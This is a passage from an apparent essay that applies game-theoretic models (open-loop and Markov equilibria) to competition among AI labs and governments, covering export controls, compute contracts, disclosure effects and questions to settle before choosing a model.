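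Other statements fit a coordination problem better. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers match the second fast-or-slow game, in which each lab prefers to go slow if the other does. OpenAI argued in a report that democratic governments should set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

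### Governments

Governments plan some of their support for the chip industry years ahead. China's state chip fund raised money in 2014, 2019 and 2024, and the US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside subsidies for factories that take years to build. A foreign lab's new model is unlikely to change such programmes straight away, so open-loop schedules can describe them reasonably well over a few years.

Export controls respond more directly to events. The US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed chips that fell just within the limits, and in October 2023 the US extended the controls to cover them. A model of this policy needs a rule that depends on what the other side can buy. It also needs to let the other side anticipate the next restriction, and Sytsma's model doesn't allow for that.

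Not every change in the controls was a reaction to China. The Biden administration issued a broader set of rules in January 2025, and the Trump administration withdrew them in May. In a model where the US is a single player with constant goals, this reversal would wrongly appear to be a response to a rival. The modeller could avoid this by making the party in power a state variable, with some chance that it changes at each election.

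Governments may also be able to hide their progress longer than companies can, because a military programme does not need customers. Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this would only partly reduce the secrecy, since a country could report every accident and still hide its most capable models.

Some proposals rely on much faster reactions. Fudenberg and Koh cite work by Hendrycks and colleagues and by the AI Futures Project on how the US and China might sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. Each country would have to detect a breach before the country that committed it had new systems that could protect it. These proposals concern what governments could do, so they are weak evidence of how governments behave now.

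The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US labs and policymakers worry that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. A model that includes only US companies would leave out this reason to keep going, which would remain even if those companies could all observe and trust one another.

### Objections to both kinds of model

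Both equilibrium concepts treat a developer as a single decision maker, but people within a company disagree. Axios quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, calling for coordination to slow the race, and Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have recently broken with Anthropic. A lab's priorities could change if one group gained influence, even if no lab's capability had changed. An open-loop schedule rules out any response to such a change. A Markov strategy could respond if the state included who was in charge, but outsiders rarely know that.

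The state is also far too large to describe fully, because it includes each lab's chips, data, algorithms, staff, money and contracts, as well as its beliefs about the other labs'. In industries with many small firms, economists can simplify by assuming that each firm responds to the long-run average of the others. This would be a poor approximation for a few large AI labs, because a single breakthrough can change who leads.

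Anthropic simplifies in another way, by making its commitments depend on broad categories, such as whether it has a significant lead and whether its competitors can show that they have contained the risk. A modeller could do the same, but the model would then have jumps. Anthropic's commitment to delay would stay the same as a competitor gradually caught up, then end once the lead no longer counted as significant. As with the climate rules that jump, players might work hard to stay on one side of the threshold.

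A third objection is that no real company could calculate these equilibria. Even the simpler open-loop equilibrium requires each developer to predict its rival's entire investment path correctly, which could mean nearly two decades for a company with contracts until 2045. Firms in established markets might learn good strategies by trial and error, but AI developers have fewer chances to do so, especially if an early mistake could be disastrous. Even the participants in the small laboratory race did not play its predicted equilibrium.

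A less demanding approach is to estimate how a rival will react and work out the best response, without solving for an equilibrium. For example, a modeller could take Anthropic's published commitments as given and ask whether a competitor would gain by improving its own safeguards. But this approach has the same weakness as Richardson's equations, because Anthropic might change its commitments if competitors started to exploit them.

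### Committed infrastructure and flexible decisions

A model that combines advance commitments with later adjustments fits the companies' behaviour better than one with a single fixed schedule or one with instant reactions to everything. Every year or so, each developer commits to a minimum amount of computing capacity. Between commitments, it can decide each week how to divide that capacity and its staff among capability, safety and customers, and when to release a model.

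This is still a Markov model if the state includes the contracts. They pass Maskin and Tirole's test because they affect what a developer can do and what it will have to pay. The model can allow for Anthropic's long contracts and its sudden delay, and for OpenAI's change of priorities after Gemini 3. Contracts with short notice periods, such as the one with SpaceX, belong with the flexible decisions.

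Long contracts can move the outcome further from an open-loop equilibrium if rivals see them and are free to change other decisions. In the 385 example, suppose early investment is computing capacity under contract and late investment is training. Visible contracts then give each lab a reason to buy more capacity, to discourage the other from doing as much training later.

In an intermediate case, only lab A's contracts are public. This resembles a race between one company that publishes its contracts for a stock market listing and another that stays private. Lab A still has this reason to buy more, but lab B gains nothing by buying extra capacity that A cannot see. The middle row of this table shows the solution to the example with the strategic term for A alone.

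| Whose contracts are public | A's early capacity | B's early capacity | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55 | 55 | 15,125 | 15,125 |
| Only A's | 63.8 | 54.3 | 15,214 | 14,756 |
| Both | 63 | 63 | 14,847 | 14,847 |

Each lab does better by publishing its contracts, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had published. A law requiring disclosure could therefore intensify the race for computing power in a market like this. In the arms race examples, where building more provokes the rival, disclosure has the opposite effect. The calculation also assumes the contracts are binding. If lab A could cancel at 90 days' notice, lab B would have less reason to cut back its own training.

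The main weakness of the mixed model is that it has not been properly tested. Most of the evidence for it comes from a few decisions by one company, which could instead reflect changes in its view of the risks. Better evidence would come from comparing how several labs changed their orders, training plans and safety budgets after the same unexpected release.

### Questions to answer before choosing a model

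1. Which decision is the model about? Computing capacity, training, releases and safety work may need separate variables, because developers can revise some of them much sooner than others.
2. How soon could a developer change its plan, and at what cost? The notice period and cancellation fee matter more than the advertised length of a contract.
3. What can rivals observe, and when? A model based on public releases may need a lag for internal models but none for large construction projects.
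4. How much could change before a response takes effect? A lag of four months may be harmless in a slow race and decisive in a fast one.
5. Do developers expect to influence their rivals? If they only update their plans after each surprise, "open-loop with revision" is a better description than Markov perfect equilibrium.
6. Would rivals respond with more capability or less, and with more safety or less? If they would not respond at all, the two equilibria may give the same answer.
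7. Can developers punish a broken promise that leaves every stock unchanged? If so, Markov strategies are too narrow, and the model should let players remember past actions.
8. Does the conclusion hold in other equilibria of the same model? A policy that works only if developers settle on one of them also needs a way to get them there.
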